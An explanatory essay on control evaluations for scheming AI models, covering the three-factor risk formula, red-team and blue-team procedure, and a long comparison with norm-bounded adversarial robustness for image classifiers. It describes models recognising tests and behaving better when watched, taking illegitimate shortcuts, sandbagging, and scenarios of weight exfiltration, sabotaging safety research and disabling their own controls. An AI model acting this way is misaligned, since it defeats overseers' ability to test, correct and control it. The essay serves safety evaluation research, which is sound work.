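# What control evaluations can show about the risk from scheming AI models

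## What is a control evaluation, and what risk does it measure?

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI model on the assumption that the model is secretly working against its developers. These safeguards are meant to prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. Examples include review of the model's work by people or other models, limits on what the model can access, and ordinary computer security. A red team plays the hostile model and tries to cause a harm that the developer has named in advance. If the red team fails, the developer has some evidence that the model would fail too. The strength of that evidence depends on what the red team could know and do, what resources it had, and how closely the test resembles the model's real use. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues introduced the method in *AI Control* (2023).

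### Scheming, and why a behavioural test may miss it

Control evaluations are meant to address the risk of scheming, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A misaligned model has objectives that differ from the ones its developers intended. The specific objectives hardly matter, as long as they give the model a reason to hide them. A covert model conceals its aims and abilities, and acts on those aims when the risk of detection is low or the gain is worth the risk. A strategic model carries out plans of several steps instead of just reacting to its immediate situation, as a merely faulty model does.

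Scheming requires all of these at once. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, its misalignment was in plain view, so people noticed. Some earlier writers used "scheming" only for models that deceive their developers during training. Balesni and colleagues also include models that start doing so during deployment, because much the same safeguards would apply.

Scheming is hard to detect with ordinary tests because it is covert. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that they treat the model as a black box and measure its outputs across many situations. If a model has a flaw that it does not hide, testing it in enough situations will probably reveal the flaw. But good behaviour in a test does not distinguish a schemer from a well-meaning model, because both would behave well.

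Balesni and colleagues give several reasons why a schemer might pass even a test that offers it an opportunity to misbehave. The model may suspect that the opportunity is not real. It may believe the opportunity is real but judge the risk of getting caught too high. Or it may act on only a tiny share of its opportunities, say 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a thousand such tests would have roughly a one in ten chance of catching any misbehavior, while a million opportunities in deployment would produce about a hundred attempts. A model could therefore pass even if it cannot tell a test from real use.

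Many models can tell when they are being tested, at least some of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. On one baited task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), who spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the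 model appeared to recognise the test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted its success rate in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted the rate in the other. Behaviour in a test can therefore differ from behaviour in use, in either direction, though these results don't show that today's models scheme. A developer who doesn't know the size or direction of the difference cannot correct for it.

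Better test design may not fully prevent models from recognizing tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks being studied arise only in high-stakes tasks, which models probably do not yet perform in real life, so the task itself may reveal that it is a test.

### The three factors

To see which part of the risk a control evaluation can reach, it helps to split the risk up. Balesni and colleagues write it as a product:

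P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it schemes)

The probabilities cover the model's whole lifecycle, including its use inside the company before any release. The developer specifies the "unacceptable outcome", such as the model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the company. The formula holds exactly even if the factors aren't independent, because a model that will scheme must be able to scheme, and each later factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Balesni and colleagues think that current methods would very likely give miscalibrated estimates of these probabilities, and they use the formula to organise the argument.

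The first factor is low if the model lacks the reasoning ability or the awareness of its own situation that scheming requires. The second is low if the developer has good reason to think the model is aligned, either because tests would have exposed a schemer or because its training was unlikely to produce one. The third is low if the model is too weak to cause the outcome even without safeguards, or if it is strong enough but the safeguards would stop it, which is what control evaluations test.

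Control evaluations in effect set the first two factors to one. They assume that the model can scheme and does, and they test what happens next. This assumption is conservative, meaning that if it is wrong, the estimated risk will be too high rather than too low. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, Soto's talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly presents safeguards as a response to a model that could already cause the harm, "regardless of whether the AI will actually try". Because no probability exceeds one, any upper bound on the third factor is also an upper bound on the whole product.

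That is a large part of the method's appeal, because so little is known about the other two factors. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too immature for a developer's main argument to depend on the second factor being low. As for what models can do, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed tests of the capabilities that loss of control would require and found weak evidence for such scenarios. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and cautions against treating the result as a sign of low risk.

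Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the problem into a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the environment in which it is deployed. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model with access to cloud computing can take actions that the same model could not take as a customer service chatbot. A control evaluation of one deployment is therefore not automatically good evidence about another.

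### How the test runs

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes red-teaming as testing a system "by methodically probing it as an adversary would". The term came to AI from cybersecurity. A threat model states the adversary's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that when Microsoft's red team models a threat, it specifies, among other things, the system under test and the actor it is imitating. Microsoft's examples of actors include a scammer and an ordinary user with no bad intent, whereas in a control evaluation the actor is the AI model itself.

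Balesni and colleagues use "threat model" more loosely, to mean both scheming in general and any of seven scenarios, including one where a model misleads its evaluators and one where it sabotages safety research. These scenarios state a goal and a harm but don't specify what the model knows or what resources it has, so whoever designs the test has to decide.

In the process Soto describes, a blue team, which is responsible for the safeguards, first decides what they will be and writes them down. A red team then instructs or further trains the model to try to defeat them. The test takes place in a stand-in for the real environment or in a copy of the developer's own production code. Soto also wants an impartial third party, a "green team", to rule on matters such as which strategies each side may use.

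The UK AISI released ControlArena, a software library for AI control experiments, in October 2025 to make them consistent and repeatable. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* describes a typical experiment, in which the model has a legitimate main task and an opportunity to pursue a harmful side task. Researchers score both. They score the main task because safeguards that blocked everything would be safe but would also stop the model from doing useful work.

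The red team can try many approaches, and the evaluation should use the worst result found rather than the average, because a scheming model would not pick its approach at random. The forum post *extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* calls this result an upper bound on the probability of unacceptable outcomes given scheming. This is true only if the red team is at least as capable as the model at getting past the safeguards.

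Balesni and colleagues propose a version with several rounds. The red team names a safety property that it thinks the model could violate and proposes a test for it. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair, and a judge decides whether the test goes ahead. If the safeguards are insufficient, the blue team must change them and a new round begins. Deployment can start when the red team has no further proposal that the judge accepts. The red team may still make new proposals after that, and the judge can then pause or restrict the deployment. Balesni and colleagues add that nobody has tested this process extensively in practice.

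A deployment often contains more than one model, since one model may review another's work. According to the same forum post, the red team usually replaces only the "untrusted" models, which might plausibly be scheming. It leaves in place the "trusted" models, which the developer considers very unlikely to scheme, perhaps because they are too weak. The first two factors therefore do not drop out entirely. The test sets them to one for the main model, but it relies on somebody's judgement that they are close to zero for each trusted model. Soto says that AISI does not yet have a clear line between trusted and untrusted models.

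### How it differs from tests of ability and tendency

Other tests address the first two factors directly. To find out whether a model can scheme, evaluators give it a goal and a strong incentive, then see whether it works out that someone with opposing aims is overseeing it and acts on that knowledge. Failure is reassuring only if the evaluators have achieved proper elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, and the model isn't sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. To find out whether a model tends to scheme, evaluators let it choose whether to do so and hope it behaves well. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests the two questions separately within one set of scenarios. Some runs measure whether agents scheme of their own accord, and others measure whether they succeed when given guidance.

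In a control evaluation, the red team supplies the bad intention, so a model that hides its own intentions does not undermine the inference as it would in a test of the model's tendencies. Hidden ability can still undermine it, because the red team usually builds its adversary from the model under suspicion. If that model holds back, the adversary will be weaker than a real scheming model. Balesni and colleagues therefore list sufficient elicitation among the assumptions that control evaluations share with tests of ability.

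### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its new model can scheme, and a 10% chance that it will if it can. Without safeguards, a scheming model would cause the unacceptable outcome 50% of the time. The developer adds safeguards, runs a control evaluation, and concludes that a scheming model would now cause that outcome 1% of the time. These numbers are made up, and the 1% depends on the evaluation being sound.

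By the developer's estimates, the safeguards cut the risk from 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4%, to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.08%. A critic who trusts none of the developer's views about the model would set the first two factors to one, so the critic's estimate falls from 50% to 1%. Their estimates of the remaining risk still differ by a factor of more than twelve, but they can agree, without settling anything about the model's motives, that the safeguards cut the risk fiftyfold and that it is now no higher than 1%.

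The low third factor may also give some protection against models that do harm without scheming. Red teams in earlier control evaluations could train and prompt the model as they liked. *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* observes that this amounts to treating the model as a schemer, the victim of poisoned training data and the target of a malicious user all at once. The protection is incomplete, because whoever poisoned the data might have taught the model methods that the red team did not think of.

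The test gives the developer no reason to trust the model more. The chance that it is running a schemer is still 8%, as it was before the test. If the safeguards lapse, or if someone steals the weights and runs the model without safeguards, the third factor returns to 50% and the risk to 4%. The 1% also covers only the outcome that the developer named. If the red team was trying to exfiltrate the weights, its failure is little evidence about whether the model could sabotage a research project without being detected.

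The figure also doesn't carry over to the next model, since greater capability is likely to raise both the first and third factors. Suppose the next model is certainly able to scheme, is no more inclined to do so than the current one, and would get past the same safeguards 20% of the time. The risk is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, which is 25 times the old figure. The developer would have to run the test again to find this out.

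## What did norm-bounded perturbations give robustness research?

Designers of a control evaluation have to decide what the red team may do. Researchers who study the robustness of image classifiers have faced the same choice for more than a decade, and most have settled on a simple rule. The attacker may change an image in any way, as long as the size of the change stays within a fixed limit. A norm is a mathematical measure of size, so changes within the limit are called norm-bounded perturbations. The rule let researchers define a worst case and search for it. It also led to a long dispute, because few real attackers would follow it.

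### Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Interest in them grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that they could change a state-of-the-art image classifier's answer with alterations that people typically couldn't see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled a classifier without changing any pixel value by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others, even those with different designs and training data.

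Ordinary training looks for a model with a low average loss, where the loss is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by a permitted change:

expected worst-case loss = E over (x, y) of [ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

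Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, whose norm ‖δ‖ can be at most ε (epsilon). E is the average over images from the usual source. The attacker looks for the δ that increases the loss most on a given image, while the developer trains f to minimize the whole expression.

If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no permitted attack on that image works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the expression averages this loss across images. A model with a robust accuracy of 70% gives the right label under every permitted change for 70% of the test images, and may fail on all the others.

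The most common choice for images is the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The usual limit is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 such values. Even in whole steps, that allows up to 17^3072 different perturbations, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. The Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead limits the total change, and a third type counts how many values have changed.

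### The linear case

For a linear classifier, anyone can work out the worst case by hand. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and picks one of two labels according to whether this score is above or below zero. Take three inputs with weights (0.5, −1.5, 2) and an ε of 0.1. An attacker who wants to push the score down lowers the first input by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.1. The score falls by 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.4. No permitted change does more, because every input has already moved as far as it may in its most harmful direction. In general, the largest possible change to the score is

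ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

or epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

A point's margin is the distance between its score and zero. An attacker who can lower a score by at most 0.4 can push a point from 0.3 to −0.1, which flips its label. A point with a score of 0.5 cannot fall below 0.1, so we know its label is safe without trying any attacks.

Random noise is much less dangerous than an attack of the same size. If each of the three inputs moved by 0.1 in a random direction, the average effect on the score would be zero, and the full drop of 0.4 would occur one time in eight. With 3,072 inputs, the chance that they all move in the harmful direction is 1 in 2^3072. But a deliberate attacker can do more damage as the number of inputs grows. At a limit of 8/255, an attacker can shift the score of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs by 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow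 and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the worst permitted changes raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much looser limit of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the digits remained legible.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, reporting significant non-linear behaviour even very close to the original input, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear case therefore explains what the limit on perturbation size means better than it explains why deep networks fail.

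### What the limit made possible

Anyone can check whether an attack stays within the limit by subtracting the original image from the altered one and finding the largest difference. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider this kind of precision necessary for a scientific claim. If a defence has no threat model, either no experiment can refute it or any experiment can. If it states a limit, one successful attack within that limit refutes the claim, while an attack outside it may be interesting but doesn't count as a break.

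The limit also lets researchers score millions of altered images without asking a person to look at them, because a small enough change should leave the correct label the same. This assumption is slightly wrong at a limit of 8/255, but automatic scoring would be impossible without something like it.

With a precise limit, a computer can search for the worst case. Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst case like the one above, but the gradient of the loss shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the full ε in whichever direction raised the loss, which gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier and a rough guess for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. They ran this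 search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not exclude a few isolated points where the loss was far higher.

Developers can use the same search to train more robust models. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, whereas training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. That result held only for their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger values of ε, networks trained against the one-step attack had no resistance to the many-step search, so the researchers trained networks against the many-step search instead.

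If an attack fails to find a perturbation that fools the model, one may still exist. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks have since defeated many published defences. Because of this, some researchers have looked for guarantees that don't depend on any particular attack.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines the property that such a guarantee has to establish. A model is ε-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x. A certifier checks this property, and it is sound if it never approves an input where the property fails. For the linear classifier above, "approve if the margin is greater than 0.4" is a sound certifier. It is also complete, since an attack exists for every point it rejects (leaving aside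 a margin of exactly 0.4). For deep networks, complete certification is NP-complete, so in practice the known methods struggle with networks of modern size. Most certifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete and may reject a robust input.

Randomized smoothing is a widely used method of this sort. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin must still win. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives one label to a noisy copy with probability p greater than a half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a σ of 0.5 and a p of 84%, the guaranteed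 radius is about 0.5. Because researchers can only estimate p by sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The sampling is also slow. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically evaluate such methods on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### How far the scores have risen

A fixed limit also lets researchers rank defences on one scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) maintains the standard leaderboard. Its default test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and an image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if all four fail. The top model on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Mądry and colleagues' early result comes from a weaker attack than AutoAttack,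 so if anything it overstates their model's robust accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model in Croce and colleagues | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Best 2019 model in Croce and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 record appears to have stood for about two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model first in June 2026. A month later, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranked a different 2024 model, MeanSparse, first, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10% in their table. They accept results from attacks tailored to a particular defence and aim to report the best known robust accuracy, so a stronger attack may explain the lower number. Either way, the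 best published defence fails on about a quarter of the images in what researchers often call a toy problem.

Some of that gap can never close. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some permitted changes make a picture of a horse stop looking like a horse. The human study was small, but if it is right, the limit of 8/255 lets attackers change images slightly too much, and a model could get a perfect score only by giving some images their original label when it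 no longer fits.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of these images right, and found that the robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on average. Part of that gap comes from the robust models' older or weaker designs. The average gap between robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design was 7.6 points.

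### Do real attackers keep to the limit?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random image from the data distribution and may add a perturbation with a norm of at most ε. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem. The closest realistic counterpart is an attacker whose changes must be indistinguishable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service with such attackers and could not find a compelling example.

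Real attackers often choose their own starting point and don't mind if people notice what they have done. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

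The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under all the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit model of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept an accuracy of 89.3% under the strongest permitted attack. They altered only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained recognisable, but the model's accuracy fell to zero.

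Robustness to norm-bounded perturbations doesn't carry over to every other kind of change to an image, even when there is no attacker. Croce and colleagues report that on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three models with norm-bounded robustness got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across other kinds of image corruption.

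An attacker may not need a perturbation at all. Every model makes some mistakes on ordinary images, so a patient attacker can keep submitting them until one fails. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy make this easier. Whether such a defence is worth having depends on how often attackers of the assumed kind turn up. Suppose that a defence loses a points of accuracy when nobody attacks and gains g points when somebody does. If attackers are present for a share p of the time and all errors are equally bad, the defence pays when

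p × g > (1 − p) × a, or equivalently p > a / (a + g).

Using results from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, Gilmer and colleagues estimated that a defence called adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This threshold implies that the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost without one. That gain came from a test with a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would shrink it. If the gain were half as large, the threshold would rise to about 13%.

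The answer also depends on which undefended model is the alternative. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the undefended model in the leaderboard's table, so using it raises expected accuracy if attackers are present more than about 1.5% of the time. It is 5.8 points less accurate than Bunzel's best ordinary classifier, which raises the threshold to about 7%, assuming that the ordinary classifier would fail on every attacked image.

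Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, added a partial dissent. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also thought developers should try to match their tests to actual conditions of use, since it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the norm-bounded problem as a toy that would make evaluation easy, and hoped that solving it would help with other problems. But he and his co-authors agree that the best solutions trained directly for the metric and did not seem to generalise.

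Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, replied the following year. They grant that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", and that passing a test under it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a model that fails under the small bound will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. They argue that if a real attacker can do everything the norm permits and more, the worst attack available to that attacker is at least as bad as the worst one within the norm.

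This is a good argument when the inclusion holds, but it doesn't always. The standard rules let the attacker set every pixel value directly and usually assume complete knowledge of the model. Someone who has to hold a printed picture up to a camera, or who knows nothing about the model, may be unable to carry out the attack that the researchers found. Some permitted changes also truly alter what an image shows, and a model that changes its answer on those hasn't failed. Carlini and colleagues are still mostly right about what a failure means, and because the critics are right about what a pass means, a norm-bounded test is much better at ruling out a claim of security than at supporting one.

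### Is certification still worthwhile?

By 2023 certified defences had progressed from toy problems to ImageNet, yet few practitioners had adopted them, and companies were deploying models known to be vulnerable. Mangal and colleagues concluded that the work was still worth doing. They regard norm-bounded robustness as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. Nobody has a formal definition of "means the same to a person" that could replace the norm, as Gilmer and colleagues also acknowledge. A certificate also guarantees that no later attack within the limit can succeed on the input it covers.

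They also show that, in theory, one model can be accurate, robust and efficient to certify if images with different labels are far enough apart, contrary to the common belief that these properties must trade off against one another. This result is about which models could exist. The gaps that Bunzel measured three years later show that developers haven't yet found such models in practice, at least among those they train to resist attacks.

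Certification removes doubt about whether someone has searched hard enough for an attack, but it doesn't show that the set of permitted changes was the right one. A certificate at 8/255 would guarantee that the model still answers "horse" after every permitted change, including any that turn the horse into something else and make that answer wrong. It also would not protect against a crop, a shift or fog.

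In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient, and say that even this problem remains largely unsolved. They say the bound made certified defences and quantitative comparisons possible. They see little hope of equally principled defences against attacks on large language models, because researchers have neither a formal definition of a successful attack nor a meaningful limit on what the attacker may try.

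## Does a fixed list of red-team powers bound the threat in the same way?

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* gives an example list of red-team powers. The red team may study the kind of inputs the model will receive, practise against the trusted model that monitors its work, and use game theory to calculate how often to attack. It is not allowed to see the specific inputs used in the evaluation. Like a limit on the size of a perturbation, such a list permits some attacks and excludes others, but it is less clear that the list defines a worst case that anyone could search for.

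### The evaluation as a game

The blue team moves first and fixes its safeguards, P. The red team has a list of powers, k, and S(k) stands for all the strategies that a red team with those powers could carry out. A strategy s is a complete plan for how the hostile model will behave, whatever it encounters. The red team picks one, the deployment runs, and the red team wins if the harm that the developer named in advance occurs. The risk is the best chance of winning that any permitted strategy offers:

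R(P, k) = max over all s in S(k) of Pr[harm, given P and s]

Each term has a counterpart in the formula for expected worst-case loss.

| Norm-bounded robustness | Control evaluation |
|---|---|
| The model, f | The safeguards, P, including any trusted models |
| A perturbation, δ | A strategy, s |
| The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | The requirement that s belongs to S(k) |
| The loss, L | Whether the named harm occurs |
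| The average over images | The average over tasks and over chance events in the deployment |

Researchers in both fields also normally make the defender go first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker goes first, because the attacker's method then produces a fixed distribution of inputs and the defender can train on samples from it.

However, the maximum is in a different place. In the robustness formula it is inside the average, because the attacker studies each image and looks for a perturbation specific to it. Here it is outside, because the red team has to choose its strategy before it sees the tasks. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the tasks and a second attack succeeds on the other half. An attacker who could prepare for each task separately would always win, while a red team that had to choose one of the attacks would win half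 the time. But a strategy can depend on the task, so if the hostile model can tell the two kinds of task apart as they arrive, it will also always win. The red team is at a disadvantage only where an attack needs preparation for one specific task, and a deployed model would usually have the same disadvantage.

### Checking, scoring and searching

Some red-team powers are nearly as easy to check as the size of a perturbation, since a log can record how many hours the red team worked and which files it opened. Checking others requires judgement. In the process that Balesni and colleagues propose, the judge decides during the game whether each attack is fair, so S(k) isn't fully defined when the game begins. Two judges who disagree about fairness would have the red team search for the maximum over different sets.

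Extra power cannot lower the maximum risk, because the larger set S(k) still contains every strategy in the smaller one. Gilmer and colleagues use this to catch bad tests of image classifiers. Some papers reported that a defence held up better against attackers with full knowledge of the model than against attackers with none. That is impossible if both found their strongest attacks, since the attackers with full knowledge could ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The same check works for red teams. If a team with the safeguards' source code does worse than a team without it, perhaps because reading the code used up its time, then the team with the code missed a stronger attack.

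Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, discuss a related check, removing the limit altogether. An attacker with no limit on changes to an image can replace it with a different one, so if the defence still appears to hold, the test is faulty. They found that this check did not carry over to language models, because even attackers with no limits needed considerable manual effort to succeed. In a control evaluation, testers can switch the safeguards off and see whether the red team's model can do the harm at all. If it can't, a low score with the safeguards on is little evidence that they work.

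A program can score the result for image classifiers, but whether it can do so in a control evaluation depends on the harm. One unacceptable outcome that Balesni and colleagues list is a model running code without monitoring during a high-stakes deployment, which system logs could confirm or rule out. Another is a model significantly delaying research on alignment or control, which even an expert would find hard to establish.

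Testers often ask a language model to judge the harder cases. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless answer. Attackers may be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same attacks. Giving the red team a side task with a definite end point avoids most of these problems, but it also encourages testers to study the harms that are easiest to score.

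The biggest difference is in the search for the worst case. Attacks on images can follow a gradient, but text changes in discrete steps, and nobody has a differentiable formula for "harmful". Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. They rely mostly on comparisons from 2024, which may be out of date now that red teams have much stronger models to help them. But even if a stronger search finds worse cases, it doesn't show that the worst one has been found. Each attempt in a control evaluation also means running a whole task instead of classifying one picture.

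### Lists that nobody can rank

Any two values of ε are easy to rank. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a model that withstands the larger limit withstands the smaller one. This only works within a single norm. For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1, neither an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 nor a Euclidean limit of 0.5 contains the other. Changing one value by 0.5 is within the Euclidean limit but exceeds the infinity-norm limit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is within the infinity-norm limit but has a Euclidean norm of about 1.74.

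Which of two lists of red-team powers is more demanding will normally depend on the safeguards, so there may be no answer until those are specified. Suppose one red team gets a full description of the safeguards and a week to work, while another gets no description and ten weeks. If the safeguards have a weakness that is obvious on paper, the first team might succeed 30% of the time and the second 10% (these figures are invented). If the weakness shows up only after long practice, the figures might be reversed.

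A developer can avoid this problem by combining the lists. A red team with both the description and ten weeks can do everything either of the other teams can, so R(P, k) for the combined list is at least as high as for either original list. But the combined test is more expensive, and safeguards that might have passed either original test may fail it.

### Why attacks on language models have no natural limit

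Rando and colleagues attribute the problem to the kind of property that developers want to guarantee. An attacker who turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog has not fooled the classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the image, so researchers needed a rule for how far an attacker may change it, and limiting the norm of the change was a rough but workable one. By contrast, a rule such as "never produce harmful output" applies to every input. If a language model breaks this rule, it hardly matters what the attacker typed, and researchers have no principled reason to exclude any input from the search.

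The attacker may also be free to change the model itself. An attacker who retrains a language model until it provides dangerous information has what they wanted, even if the model is now worse at everything else, whereas retraining an image classifier to give wrong answers would have shown nothing of interest. Rando and colleagues therefore think today's attackers have more powers than earlier ones, with less agreement on which powers count.

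Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that attacks on language models lack a fixed limit because of researchers' choices, not because of anything about the models. Researchers could set artificial limits, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length or make a limited number of changes to a sentence, but the field has mostly chosen not to because it wants to study real attackers. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers should say whether they are studying real security or a well-defined scientific problem, and have little hope for the first if researchers cannot make progress on the second. Schwinn and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions independently, also want researchers to break the subject into smaller, measurable problems.

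Another objection is that a rule without exceptions should be easier to enforce, since the defender doesn't have to work out what the right answer would have been. Rando and colleagues reply that harmful information can take many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look innocent.

Control evaluations have the same problem. The rule "the weights must not leave the company's servers" must also hold for every input, and the adversary chooses all of the model's output rather than altering an image someone else supplied. Measuring how far the output departs from what an honest model would have written would not help testers much, because a single changed line in a program can do great damage, while a small change to an image rarely alters its correct label.

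### What a fixed deployment restores

The main difficulty is that similar outputs can have very different effects, not that there are so many of them. A model that may write at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 100,000^1000 possible outputs, a number with roughly 5,000 digits. The usual limit on changes to a CIFAR-10 image already allows a number of perturbations with nearly 3,800 digits, and researchers routinely search that set. They can do so because nearby perturbations usually have similar effects, which lets them improve an attack a little at a time. Two commands that differ by a single token may do entirely different things.

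Fixed permissions help more because they limit the real adversary, whereas few real attackers have any reason to stay within ε. A model with no internet connection, for example, cannot send anything over the internet, whatever its plan. But the model may try to change its permissions, and one scenario in Balesni and colleagues is a model that disables its own controls. If the permissions are among the safeguards under test, the red team must be free to break them. The developer can treat a permission as fixed only if something outside the model's reach enforces it.

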